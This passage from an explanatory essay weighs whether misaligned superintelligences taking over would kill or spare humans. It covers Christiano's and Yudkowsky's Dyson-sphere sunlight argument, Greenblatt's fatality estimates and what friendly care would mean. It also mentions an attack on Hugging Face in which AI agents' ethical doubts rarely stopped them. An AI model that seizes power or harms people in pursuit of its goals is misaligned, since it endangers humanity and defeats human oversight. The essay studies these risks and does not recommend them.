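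Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. He thought a weak AI might have to kill people to win, and AIs at war with one another might be unable to risk even a few days' delay. An AI might also have a preference that conflicts with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre. He also accepted that an AI would eventually stop being kind if its developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

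The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to that last worry, because the agents' ethical doubts rarely stopped them. Those doubts might have been enough if the agents had had nothing to gain. A system's slight concern for people protects them only if it outweighs what the system would gain by harming them.

### The price of sunlight

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky responds to people who think superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. He assumes a superintelligence would want to surround the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere). It would have to leave a gap in the collectors for the Earth to get its usual sunlight.

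The size of the gap is easy to calculate. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light reaches the Earth, it has spread over a sphere whose radius d is the distance from the Sun. The Earth blocks a disc of radius R. The Earth's share of the light is therefore:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

R is about 6.4 million metres and d is about 150 billion metres. The share comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion.

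Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't send $77 to everyone who asked. His fortune would cover about 2.2 billion such payments, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on, so he would pay for any particular one only if he wanted to.

A superintelligence that would lose little by sparing people therefore needs only a weak motive to do so, but it does need one. If it valued human survival at a millionth of everything it could get by using all the Sun's light, leaving the gap would gain it about 2,200 times as much as it lost. If it placed no value on human survival, it would lose a little by leaving the gap and gain nothing, so it wouldn't leave one.

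If the superintelligence did care about people, it might not even need to leave the gap. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food would take much more power. Still, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive could do so in a much smaller Solar System than ours.

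Christiano and Yudkowsky could both accept this arithmetic, but it can't settle their disagreement about how likely an AI is to have the right kind of care for humans. Christiano argues that some slight care is likely, while Yudkowsky argues that the size of the Solar System wouldn't protect humans from an AI that lacked it.

A superintelligence might also be easygoing and stop after taking a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that persist with hard problems, because those make more money. Even a lazy superintelligence might build a more energetic one to work for it. People would be safe on this basis only if every superintelligence, and everything it built, were easygoing.

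### How many people might die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized nearly all power. He estimates that about half of the people then alive would die, on average, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent. His count of deaths includes people whose brains an AI rewires so completely, and without consent, that they become different people.

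| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone. A 25 percent chance of extinction, plus about 35 percent of people dying in the other 75 percent of cases, works out to roughly half of people dying on average.

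Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have some slight motive to keep people alive. The motive could be affection or something more self-interested, such as expecting to meet aliens who would reward them for sparing humanity. He gives about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, perhaps because the AIs were impatient or caught in an industrial race. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough to save people from industrial expansion. The motive would protect people much less during the takeover, when killing them might help the AIs win.

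These figures depend heavily on the 85 percent. One reader put the chance of even a little care at no more than 15 percent. If the chance that it wouldn't be enough stays at 20 percent, the 70 percent falls to at most 12 percent. Commenting on Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 percent chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 percent. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The notes are most useful for showing which assumptions matter, and they don't support the claim that everyone would certainly die.

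### Degrees of friendliness

People might survive an unfriendly superintelligence without living well. If it cared just enough to prevent extinction, it might choose whichever way of keeping people alive used the fewest resources. According to Redwood Research, leaving the Earth intact would probably use less than a billionth of the AIs' resources. Boiling the oceans and keeping people in a shelter would use even less, and scanning people's brains and running the copies as software might use only about a trillionth.

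People might do better than that and still get very little of what was possible. In 2001 Yudkowsky worried that an AI that was humanity's ally but not its friend might "pension us off", giving people 1 percent of the galaxy for having been its parents and keeping the rest. He called that share, at least a billion stars, a decent payoff. Bostrom, who thought even a tiny share could be enough, might agree. Yudkowsky was more worried that the gift would come with a restriction that destroyed part of humanity's potential and that people would have no way to appeal.

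How bad this seems depends on what you hoped for. Soares cares most about humanity making something wonderful of the whole universe, so whether people die or live on in an alien zoo matters less to him. A reader of his post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance of "doom" may mean extinction or only the loss of humanity's control over its future.

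A superintelligence that exterminates people or shuts them in a shelter is unfriendly under the definition used here. One that gave people a billion stars and left them in peace might count as friendly, if they could rely on this to continue. One that treated people well only because it gained from trading with them would probably not count as friendly, since it would have no reason to continue once their work was worth less to it than their land.

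People might survive if a superintelligence gave their lives just a billionth of the weight it gives everything else, provided that it cared about them and not about some improved version of them. To have a large share of the future and decide for themselves what to do with it, they would need it to care about their wishes much more.
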